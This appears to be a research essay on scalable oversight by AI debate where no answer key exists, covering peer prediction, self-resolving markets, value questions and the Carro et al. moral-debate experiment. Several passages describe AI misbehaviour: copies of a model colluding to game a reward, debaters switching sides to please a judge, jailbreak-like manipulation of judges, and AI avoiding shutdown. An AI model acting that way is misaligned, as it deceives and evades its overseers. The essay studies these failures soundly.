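where *yₖ* is the share that the person predicted for answer *k*. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Everyone in the example gets about −0.03. If the two scores have equal weight, all the gains and losses add up to zero.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions give them information about what others think. Suppose that economists know that either 50% or 10% of their colleagues favour a policy, and consider the two equally likely. An economist who favours it will take this as a sign that the figure is 50%, and will expect about 43% of colleagues to say yes. One who opposes it will expect about 24%. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, their expected information scores are:

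| Economist's real opinion | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Both do best by saying what they think. Karger and colleagues report that a 2017 experiment by Frank and colleagues found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

But people can be honest and wrong. If 15% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects the figure to be 5%, those who repeat the rumour each score ln 3, or about 1.1. If a debater convinces everyone with a bad argument, so that they all answer yes and predict that everyone else will too, each person scores 0, the same as if the argument had been good.

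People can also collude to make an answer more common than predicted. Suppose 20 people out of 100 would honestly answer yes and everyone predicts 20%. If ten of the others secretly agree to say yes, the share rises to 30%, and each of the ten earns an information score of 0.41 instead of 0. The organisers would see the same numbers if 30 people really believed the answer was yes.

The method needs many respondents, so it suits a panel of judges better than a pair of debaters. It could discourage judges from giving the verdict they think the developer wants. Rewarding Alice with the information score of her answer would be risky, because she would gain from making judges underestimate how many others agreed with her. She might persuade each judge that few others were clever enough to see that she was right.

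### Letting the last forecast settle the market

Prediction markets normally pay people according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with a forecast by someone who has seen all the earlier forecasts.

1. The first participant sees a starting probability and changes it in the light of what they know.
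2. The market then closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. If it stays open, another participant sees the earlier forecasts and gives a new one, and so on.
4. When the market closes, the organisers pay people for how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one. The last few participants receive a flat fee.

If a participant changes the probability from *p* to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

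*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose Alice raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. She earns about 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses about 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The final participant doesn't know the truth but has more information than anyone before them, so Alice's best guess at their forecast is her own honest estimate. The flat fee is necessary because someone near the end of the line could sway the final forecast directly. Alice is further from the end, and many people after her with their own information can correct any false impression she creates.

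Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if everyone is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs and knows that the others do too, and if each person's information is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is given. They point out that the usual guarantees for ordinary prediction markets also need this independence. But when it fails in an ordinary market, the outcome can still expose the mistake. If everyone in a self-resolving market relies on the same flawed study, the last participant will probably confirm the error, and the organisers will pay people for spreading it.

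The payment rule gives nothing to a group that simply repeats the starting probability, but participants can still coordinate in other ways. If the first participant jumps from 50% to 99% and everyone after that repeats 99%, the first earns about 0.64 and the others earn nothing. People might refuse to go along with this for no reward, but copies of one AI model might do so regardless of which copy received the reward.

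*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of a simpler idea, an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price. It compares such a market to a bubble, since the asset has no value apart from what people will pay for it. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the traders had thought they were betting on the replications. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how people would trade if they knew that no outcome was coming.

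Debate resembles a self-resolving market in that the debaters' reward depends on what the judge believes at the end. But the last participant in the market has information that didn't come from Alice or Bob, while a debate judge may know only what the debaters chose to say, which makes the judge's final belief a poor substitute for the truth. A developer could improve on this by showing the debate to a series of people who each do their own research and make a forecast, then rewarding the debaters according to the last forecast. This would take much more work than getting a single verdict, and it would help only if the researchers could find evidence that the debaters hadn't selected for them.

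### Two months of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a joint project between people with opposing views. In it, 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts tried to work out why they disagreed about how dangerous AI will be to humanity over the next century. The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament that had revealed large differences between the two groups.

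The participants spent many hours on the project during April and May 2023. The "concerned" group, all of them subject experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The 22 participants' failure to agree suggests that exchanging arguments may not be enough to settle a question like this, even among well-informed people who are trying to understand each other. If a judge leaned strongly towards one side after a short debate on the same question, that would be weak evidence that the side was right. However, this was a small sample and not a test of AI debate, since there was no weaker judge and no prize for persuading anyone. The lack of agreement also doesn't show that the discussion went badly, because one group may have been right not to move.

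The groups also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. To measure how much each event mattered, the institute asked for conditional forecasts and published them in *adversarial-collab* with the code and data behind its analysis. One of the most useful was a finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

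### Nearer events as stand-ins

A simplified example shows why even a good indicator may not bring people together. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the risk of a catastrophe this century, and agree that some event in the next few years would make them both more worried:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 30% | 5% |
| Risk if it happens | 34% | 10.5% |
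| Risk if it doesn't | 14% | 0.5% |

Each column is consistent with the rules of probability, because the last two figures, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the first. If the event happens, Bob's estimate will rise more than tenfold, but the gap between his estimate and Alice's will grow from 19 points to 23.5. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 13.5. Each also expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. By Alice's probabilities, Bob's estimate will rise to 3.5% on average, and by Bob's, Alice's will fall to 15%.

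Indicators make part of the dispute checkable. In a few years, a developer can score Alice's 30% and Bob's 5%, and could reward them for many such forecasts using the methods that work for a bill or an election. Agreeing on the indicator in advance also helps. If the event happens and Bob says it means nothing, Alice can quote the 10.5% he gave earlier. He may have learned something since then that justifies a smaller change, but he has to tell the judge what it is.

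No event in the next few years will test the last two rows of the table. Bob could forecast every indicator perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they imply for the rest of the century. The debaters have therefore replaced a dispute about a distant event with one about how much a nearer event matters, which the judge may find just as hard to settle.

Two debaters may agree on an indicator that would change their minds but understand it quite differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether an AI system would count as able to survive a shutdown if it only started new copies of itself when someone switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought that breaking into the clusters would be much harder than meeting the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

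For some questions about distant consequences, past cases can show how well an early indicator predicts later results. Suppose Alice says that migrants' employment after five years is a good sign of whether residents will be better off after thirty. She could collect immigration policies from the 1980s and check whether those with good early employment figures also had good long-term results. Bob could argue that the economy has changed too much since then, or that the figures leave out something important. The indicator's past record would still give the judge some evidence, whereas indicators of catastrophes caused by AI have no such record.

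Indicators can also become targets. If a developer rewards a model for recommending policies that raise employment after five years, the model may learn to favour a policy that pushes migrants quickly into poor jobs over one that trains them first, even if the training would leave everyone better off after thirty years. Using several indicators makes this less likely, but someone has to decide how much each one counts.

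*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes measuring relevance by reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster would predict how the others judge long-range scenarios and how informative they consider a question. This would give forecasters a reason to think carefully about which nearer events matter, and could discourage a debater from choosing an indicator that only its own side takes seriously. But if the whole panel overrates the same indicator, forecasters will score highest by overrating it too.

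## Value questions and what a verdict could be right about

A judge who knew everything an immigration policy would do over the next thirty years would still have to decide how much each effect should count, and people disagree about what would make that decision correct. There are three main possibilities:

1. The verdict matches a moral fact, which holds whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. The verdict matches what the judge would endorse after long and well-informed reflection.
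3. The verdict is a decision, and there is nothing for it to match.

### What counts as a lie about values

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For a value question, the meaning of this claim depends on what makes a verdict correct.

If there are moral facts, a debater who presents a moral falsehood as true is lying, and the claim implies that such a debater usually loses to a competent opponent. This can only happen if judges' moral sense is good enough for sound arguments to move them towards the truth. Suppose it is a moral fact that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's, but nearly every judge feels sure that it doesn't. The honest debater needs a premise that the judge will accept, and there may not be one. Irving and colleagues ask whether people can be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. They point to belief bias, the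 tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, it may also depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Nobody can measure how often these problems lead to a wrong verdict, because that would require already knowing the moral facts.

If a correct verdict is one that the judge would endorse after reflection, a debater lies by persuading the judge of an answer that the judge would reject after reflection. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie then means that misleading the judge in this way is harder than exposing the attempt. Researchers could partly test this by giving some judges a month, a library and the best objections to their verdict, and counting how many change their minds. But the definition requires much more reflection than a month allows. It also depends on who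 the judge is. A judge might endorse a verdict that the people affected would not, and if the judge is an AI model, it is unclear why anyone should care what it would endorse.

If the verdict is only a decision, no answer is true or false, so a debater can't lie about the answer. It can still lie about the facts, misstate what a principle implies, or claim a conviction it doesn't have. The claim that lies are easy to refute applies only to statements like these. Critics could fault the judge for relying on something false, but not for picking the wrong side. Judge accuracy would be undefined, though researchers could still calculate a win rate. Soto distinguishes questions whose true answers are hard to establish from questions that have no true answer, and puts ethics in the second group.

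### Learning values by asking people

Irving and Askell defend a version of the reflective view in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They use "human values" to mean people's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. They don't think simple rules can describe these preferences, partly because values are entangled with facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender only works if the system applying it can recognise gender. Buolamwini and Gebru found that several commercial programs with an error rate of 1% on white men failed to recognise black women up to 34% of the time. A system could therefore follow a good rule and still treat people unfairly because of a factual mistake.

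People often can't state the rules behind their moral intuitions, but they can judge particular cases. Irving and Askell therefore propose asking people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, and training a model on the answers. Nobody has to separate facts from values first, since people can judge that it is better for a system to say "rain falls from clouds" or "rain is good for plants" than to say the opposite.

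The wording of the questions matters. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second player, who decides how much to return. The right thing to do may be to return at least half in some communities and a different amount in others. Researchers could learn what a community considers right by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return.

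Direct answers can also be wrong because people are biased, don't know enough or haven't had time to think. Irving and Askell believe there is still a right answer in such cases, which is the one a person would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell set aside whether anything is good in a more objective sense, because that kind of goodness can't yet be used as a training target. Debate is their example of a method that tries to approximate reflective equilibrium. In a debate, a person chooses between A and B in light of an argument, rather than being asked directly, and an opposing debater can point out what the argument leaves out.

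The main advantage of this view is that it doesn't require anyone to settle what morality is. People with very different theories of ethics agree that a judgment is more trustworthy if the person making it was calm, knew the facts and had heard both sides. Debate can improve these conditions even if nobody knows what conclusion reflection would reach. An opponent is also well placed to point out factual mistakes, and biases that people would be embarrassed to discover. People don't all have to agree in the end, either. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive reflection, and would consider a system aligned if it recognised them and chose actions that were reasonable either way.

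Irving and Askell also describe an experiment that could test part of this view without a full answer key. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or an African American-sounding name. The name significantly changed an applicant's chance of a response. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to a decision like this. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a response, but most people agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose that judges call back 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 7% with the other, but 8% of both after debates. Debate would have removed a bias that most of the judges themselves would reject, even though nobody knows whether 8% is the right rate.

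Debate could also increase the gap. Irving and Askell warn that a judge who likes hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They also doubt that removing all of a person's errors would reveal a perfectly rational core. Moral judgment comes from many parts of the brain, and reasoning is only one of its sources, so it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They argue that a conversation meant to convince a person can still make sense if that person relies on intuition and emotion. This is true, but that reliance makes it harder to say what a convinced judge has got right.

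The résumé experiment works because people disown the bias once they see it. But in many moral disagreements, both sides understand their own values and stand by them.

### One dilemma and two judges

Suppose a woman has promised to drive her brother home from hospital after minor surgery. That morning, the local food bank loses its only driver, and unless she takes over, 30 households will get their food two days late. She can't do both, and nobody else is free. Her brother could get home safely by taxi, but he is nervous and was counting on her. Alice and Bob agree on every fact, but Alice argues that the woman should keep her promise, and Bob argues that she should drive for the food bank.

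Two judges hear the debate and also agree about how bad each outcome would be. On a scale they share, the late deliveries are a harm of 8 and the brother's taxi ride is a harm of 3. They differ only on *k*, how bad it is to break a promise apart from any harm that results. She should keep her promise if

3 + *k* > 8

or in other words if *k* is more than 5. For the first judge *k* is 7, so Alice wins. For the second it is 2, so Bob wins. Neither judge has misunderstood anything.

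The judge could still check much of this debate. If Bob had claimed that she only said she would try to come, Alice could have quoted the text message with the promise. The hospital's rules would show whether patients may leave alone in a taxi after an anaesthetic, and the food bank's records would show how many households were waiting. The judge could also check the arithmetic, and it would have been a plain mistake for a debater to say that she should keep her promise if *k* was more than 3.

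Alice and Bob can test each other's principles too. If Alice says that helping strangers never justifies breaking a promise, Bob can ask whether the woman should drive past someone who has collapsed in the road. Almost every judge would say no, so Alice has to make the weaker claim that this promise outweighs this harm. If correct verdicts are the ones people would endorse after reflection, the judge's reaction can count as evidence. Even if a verdict is only a decision, Bob has shown that accepting Alice's first principle would commit the judge to something the judge rejects.

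Zoom-in ends at the claim that *k* is more than 5, which the debaters can't divide further. They may still have evidence about it if *k* is a fact about the judge. Suppose the first judge said last week that a man was right to break a similar promise in order to prevent a net harm of 4. Bob can point out that this implies *k* is less than 4. The judge then has to change one of the two verdicts or find a relevant difference between the cases. Bob has exposed a contradiction but hasn't shown which verdict was wrong.

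Both judges could accept the conditional verdict that she should keep her promise if breaking it would be worse in itself than a harm of 5. A developer could train debaters on verdicts like this and leave the value of *k* to the people affected by the decision. Real dilemmas are messier because people don't think about promises in numbers, and they would probably disagree about the 8 and the 3 as well.

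### An experiment without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, starting from a set of 300. Of these, 250 were moral dilemmas and scenarios, and 50 were contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, someone who has promised to drive a brother home from hospital is tempted by a concert ticket.

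The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions. This filter makes it more reasonable to call the answers beliefs, but it probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas, where debate might have been most useful.

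The researchers tested whether the models would stick to these beliefs when trying to win. They described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge. They switched much less often when they were told nothing about the judge, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (*p* < .0001). Having an opponent made no consistent difference. The two OpenAI models switched more often before debates, while Claude and Gemini switched more often before consultancies.

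In Irving and colleagues' original game, debaters choose their own answers, in the hope that they will choose true ones. These models instead tended to choose answers they predicted the judge would prefer. If both debaters did this in a real debate, they might choose the same answer, leaving nobody to argue for the other side. However, these models had not trained on debate and were prompted to convince the judge. Training might teach them that an unwelcome answer can win if it is easier to defend.

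Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. Every pair of models debated every question twice, so that each could defend both answers, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. The win rates were:

| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% |
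| o3 | GPT-4o | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% |
| o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% |

The most persuasive model, o3, therefore had a large advantage. Each model defended both answers equally often, so o3 could not have got ahead by being given the easier side. It must have won on some questions whichever answer it defended. If those questions have one right answer, o3 won some debates while defending the wrong one.

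In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings. If the order of speaking made no difference, the second debater should win about 145 of the 290 debates between two models. Speaking second doesn't make a moral view any more likely to be right, so this advantage is a fault under any account of what makes a verdict correct.

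The judge also usually gave the same answer to a given question. It gave its more common answer in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, 85.9% of sequential debates and 77.7% of consultancies, where 50% would mean an even split. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge might also have been responding to better arguments on one side. For example, one scenario asks whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they do, and it would be worrying if the judge often changed its answer to that.

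### Arguing from belief and arguing from truth

Carro and colleagues also gave each model two Elo ratings, one for defending what it believed and one for defending the opposite. All four models had a higher rating for defending what they believed. The researchers conclude that this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They count a debater as lying when it defends something it believes is false, even if it is true.

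This conclusion goes further than the evidence, for two reasons. First, the judge may already have agreed with the debaters. Suppose the judge ignores every argument and always gives its own opinion, and the debaters share that opinion on 80% of the questions. Models will then win 80% of the time when defending what they believe and 20% of the time when defending the opposite, even though their arguments had no effect. Language models do seem to share many moral opinions. For example, when the choice was between obeying the law and keeping a promise, the debaters consistently put the law first.

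A fairer test would use questions on which two models disagree. Both would defend the same answer against the same opponent, and the researchers could see whether the model that believed the answer won more often. The test would also tell debaters the truth about the judge. In the published prompts, the researchers described the judge to debaters as vindictive or otherwise difficult, but they gave the judge no such character and asked it to be objective. A model defending a view it rejected may have lost partly because it was trying to please the judge described in its prompt rather than the actual one.

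The other reason is that beliefs can be false. Suppose two copies of a model debate, so that exactly one of them defends what the model believes, and that this copy wins 60% of the time. If the model's beliefs are correct on a share *b* of the questions, the correct answer will win with probability

0.6*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*)

which is 58% if *b* is 0.9, but only 46% if *b* is 0.3. An advantage for sincere debaters therefore helps the truth when the model is usually right and hurts it when the model is usually wrong. If there are moral facts, the experiment supports debate only to the extent that language models know them. If correct verdicts are what people would endorse after reflection, it matters how well the models' opinions match those. If verdicts are only decisions, the most the experiment could show is that insincerity is a handicap. That might still be useful, because a developer would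 learn something about what the model thinks.

Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (*p* < .0001 for each). These arguments also attacked the opponent slightly more often. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI.

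The two findings don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which answer was right after a whole debate. A debater defending an unpopular view may also need more evidence to be taken seriously. But the result is a reason to be careful about asking judges to reward the better argument rather than the answer they prefer, because in this experiment that might have rewarded debaters for saying what they didn't believe.

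Human judges may be swayed more by how many factual claims a debater makes than by how many of them are accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI systems and people could change someone's view on a British policy question. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the AI systems had to write messages as short and as slowly as debaters whom the researchers had coached. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that the persuader had made things up (*r* = 0.05).

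No opponent pointed out the false claims, and a word limit in a debate would remove much of the advantage of saying more. Still, a win can reflect how many reasons a judge heard as well as how good they were. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Forgetting an argument is different from rejecting it on reflection, but a verdict given straight after a debate may be a poor guide to what the judge will think next year.

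### Whether moral reasoning can withstand training

Carro and colleagues used debaters that had never trained against their judge. In the forum discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, Dai raised a worry about what happens when debaters do train against the judge. He thinks human philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that where people end up depends on which ideas they meet first. In his view, people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. As evidence, he mentions the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and the analytic philosophers who confidently disagree with one another and rarely change their minds.

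Dai hopes that people can still make philosophical progress if left to themselves, though he says he doesn't understand how. He thinks the process "probably can’t withstand much external optimization pressure." Training debaters on verdicts applies this pressure, because it searches through a huge number of arguments for the ones that move the judge. It may also lead debaters to ask judges questions they have never considered. Dai expects some judges to answer in confusion and others to need a long time to think. In the worst case, a debater might find an unusual input that works on a person as a jailbreak works on a language model.

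The promise dilemma shows how path dependence could affect a verdict. Suppose a judge accepts any principle that sounds reasonable and fits what they have already accepted. If Alice speaks first, she can persuade the judge that a promise gives someone a right that others can't take away to reduce total harm. The judge then rejects Bob's claim that the woman should prevent as much harm as she can, because it conflicts with Alice's principle. If Bob had spoken first, the judge would have rejected Alice's principle instead. In either case, the judge might reflect for years and build a consistent view around what they first accepted. There would then be no single answer that the judge would endorse after reflection, and a debater who chose the opening argument would in effect choose the answer.

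Irving, who helped write the safety case, is more optimistic. He told Dai that people might make progress on the hard philosophical problems, and that imperfect theories can still be useful. Newtonian physics, for example, is wrong but works well over a wide range of conditions, and physicists could see where it failed long before they had a better theory. Dai replied that nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories are right, and that it would be disastrous to build an AI system that relied on Newtonian physics for every question about physics, especially if the system had adversaries. Irving's answer depends on restricting which questions people ask.

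Soto replies differently, arguing that choosing values well is a separate problem from getting debate to work. Debate is supposed to get AI systems to report honestly on questions that have answers. Even if it did this perfectly, people would still have to decide what they want, just as they would without debate. A method for finding out what an immigration policy will do hasn't failed just because voters use the results unwisely.

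Dai would need to show that debate makes moral reasoning worse than it is without debate. People already form their moral views from whatever arguments they encounter, often in an order nobody chose, and a good opponent might correct some of the resulting mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of judges the same arguments but starting each group with a different side. If the groups' verdicts grew closer as the debate went on, longer debates might be enough to solve the problem. If the verdicts stayed apart, that would support Dai's claim, particularly if debaters trained against such judges could drive them further apart. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debaters had an advantage when they spoke second, which shows that order can affect an AI judge's verdicts but not that the effect lasts.

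Soto would need to show that developers can keep value questions out of the debates they rely on. This is difficult if Irving and Askell are right that facts and values are entangled, and Soto's own view of decision theory makes it harder. He argues that one of its main technical puzzles is really about choosing which beliefs to start from, and that this choice takes a kind of moral deliberation. If so, a debate about how to design an AI agent could depend on a value judgment that neither the judge nor the developer had noticed.

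A debate about whether to release a new model raises the same difficulty. The debaters might discuss how likely the model is to cause serious harm, which is a factual question, and how much risk the public should bear, which is a question of values. Soto's reply works if the judge can assess the likelihood of harm without being influenced by views on acceptable risk. Researchers could test this by having judges with different attitudes to risk hear the same debate and estimate only the probability of harm. If the cautious judges consistently gave higher estimates, debaters would have a reason to appeal to the judge's values even on factual questions.

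## Letting debaters argue that a question cannot be settled

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer every question, because sometimes the debaters don't know the answer and sometimes the argument would take too long. If the judge still has to pick one of two answers, the verdicts on these questions will look like any others, and nobody will know which ones to ignore. In their 2018 paper, they therefore proposed letting a debater win by admitting ignorance, as long as it also shows that the ignorance is justified.

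Without that condition, a debater could answer every question with "nobody knows". In the vacation debate, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that she can't offset. If he says that Bali is warmer, she can mention Alaska's glaciers, and her claim stands if the judge doesn't know how to weigh warmth against glaciers. If he shows that the traveller's doctor has forbidden cold weather, she loses.

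In the example of the coin that nobody reveals, a debater could win this way immediately, even if both debaters saw how the coin landed, because it is the judge's ignorance that matters. That ignorance is justified if nothing the debaters can show would remove it.

Experiments that assign sides usually don't let debaters argue that a question cannot be settled. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters that the question had a single correct answer and that they were not allowed to concede. The judge could express doubt by giving both answers a similar probability, but neither debater had a reason to argue for doubt.

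### Two game trees

Irving and colleagues illustrate justified ignorance with two small games. One player, Max, wants the game to end on a high number, and the other, Min, wants a low one. Max moves first. The debate is about whether the game is worth 4 or less when both play their best, and the debaters may play only two moves, although one branch is three moves deep. These trees work in the same way as theirs, with some numbers filled in:

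| | Min's choices if Max goes left | Min's choices if Max goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow tree | 4 or 6 | 2, or let Max choose between 5 and 3 |
| Deep tree | 4 or 6 | 10, or let Max choose between 5 and 3 |

Suppose Max claims that two moves aren't enough to settle the question. This claim fails in the shallow tree. If Max goes left, Min takes the 4, and if Max goes right, Min takes the 2. Min can therefore prove that the game is worth at most 4 without entering the three-move branch.

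In the deep tree, Max goes right and the claim succeeds. Min can either take the 10, which does not help prove that the game is worth 4 or less, or enter a branch too long for the debate to finish. With one more move, Max would choose the 5, so the game is worth 5. A two-move debate cannot establish that, so it should leave the question open.

A debater therefore has to show that the unexplored branches matter, which is harder than showing that they exist. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. If long branches were enough to justify claiming ignorance, a debater could do so for almost any position. Irving and colleagues would instead have the debaters play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the position can be decided;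 otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer games.

In a game, everyone can see whether any moves are left, but whether a question can be settled is a matter of judgment. In a dispute about the economy in thirty years, Alice might claim that the answer cannot be known, and Bob might respond with a careful study of another country. The judge would have to decide whether the study settles the question or only bears on it, and a skilled debater could mislead the judge into either conclusion.

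### Too much doubt and too little

If judges are too easily persuaded that nobody can know anything, debaters do best by always arguing for ignorance, and debate becomes useless. If judges are too reluctant to accept ignorance, debaters can talk them into confident answers on questions that should have stayed open. Irving and colleagues point out that a developer would notice only the first problem.

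If a developer runs 100 debates and the judge declares the question open in 95 of them, anyone can see the problem without an answer key. Too few open verdicts are harder to notice. Suppose the judge declares 30 questions open when 50 should have been. The 20 questions wrongly treated as settled look like the 50 rightly treated as settled. Bob was supposed to expose those mistakes by arguing that Alice should have admitted ignorance, but he either failed to persuade the judge or didn't try. Slightly too many open verdicts are also hard to notice, because 60 might be the right number or ten too many.

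Michael and colleagues suggested a stricter rule, under which the judge gives a verdict only when one side has supplied positive proof. The fewer questions allow such proof, the more the judge must leave unanswered. In an earlier invented example, debaters had decisive evidence on 30 of 100 questions, and judges were right 80% of the time on those and 50% on the rest. A judge who answered every question would get 59 right and 41 wrong, while one who followed the rule would get 24 right and 6 wrong and leave 70 unanswered.

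That seems a reasonable trade if the judge would only have been guessing on those 70 questions. But if weaker evidence would have made the judge right on 70% of them, the rule gives up 49 correct answers to avoid 21 mistakes. Forecasts often have only this weaker kind of evidence. Nobody can supply positive proof in advance that a bill will pass by June, so a strict judge would refuse to answer, even if a good forecaster could say something useful.

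The rule also changes a losing debater's incentives. If an open question counts as a draw, a debater with a bad case doesn't have to make its own answer convincing, so it will try to stop the other side from completing its proof, for instance by stalling. An honest debater can also run out of turns, as with the chain of four links in a three-round debate, where the judge would leave the question open although the answer was yes. Wrongly leaving a question open is usually safer than making a confident mistake, but it gives developers fewer verdicts to train on.

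### Errors in unknown places

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that if people judge some debates better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they can't confidently judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made systematic human error one of its research topics. AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes the task as designing a process in which judges still train a model to do good work despite their biases, limited attention and moral blind spots. Its suggestions include giving more weight to confident judges, pooling several judgments, letting judges confer and giving them more time. It also asks whether non-experts could tell from some sign that an AI model's statement is trustworthy, as they can sometimes tell from a human expert's tone and crispness.

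The agenda assumes that an output's quality has a ground truth that someone could in theory know. That covers questions whose answers are hidden or pending, but not a moral question that may have no answer. Even where an answer exists, helping judges is difficult. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges who received extra help did no better overall than people who just consulted an already accurate model.

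Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate tolerate errors that nobody has located. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly:

*P*(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε

where *x* is a question drawn at random from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to defeat her. Bob may mark a share ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked one, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this treatment.

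Alice claims that most of 90 studies find a drug effective, and 60 of them do. Suppose that μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions, including one about each study, and ε is 1%. Bob can overrule ten answers, which leaves 50 of the 90 studies on Alice's side, so she still wins. If her argument had been a chain of five steps, he could have defeated it by overruling only one.

The method doesn't identify the questions that people get wrong. A developer could still use it to show that a question is unsettled by running two debates. Alice would argue for the statement in the first and for its opposite in the second. If she lost both, people's answers would not be reliable enough to establish either the statement or its opposite. This test would give justified ignorance a fairly exact meaning, though Irving's post doesn't propose it.

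The outcome depends on the choice of μ. If it covered 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, Bob could overrule 100 answers, including those about all 90 studies, and Alice could not win with any evidence about the drug. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised a similar problem using a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The facts relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the facts about all programs, so Bob could reject every one of them.

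Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from the ones trained debaters would ask them. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions and wrong about nearly every question in a debate, because the debaters have steered it towards the other 1%. A developer can learn which questions the debaters ask by watching them, but not how often people answer those questions correctly.

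He also suggests that the developer keep Bob's choices consistent by freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question that comes up. The developer can sample questions from μ to check whether Cliff rejects too many. However, Cliff has to work out a good strategy before the argument begins, which is difficult.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that if μ is known, developers can sometimes roughly estimate the error rate by comparing ordinary answers with better ones from a larger team with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this isn't ideal, because it bases the margin for error on what still allows progress rather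 than on what is safe. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a richer model of human error, because tiredness mostly causes random mistakes, whereas manipulation can push judges in a chosen direction.

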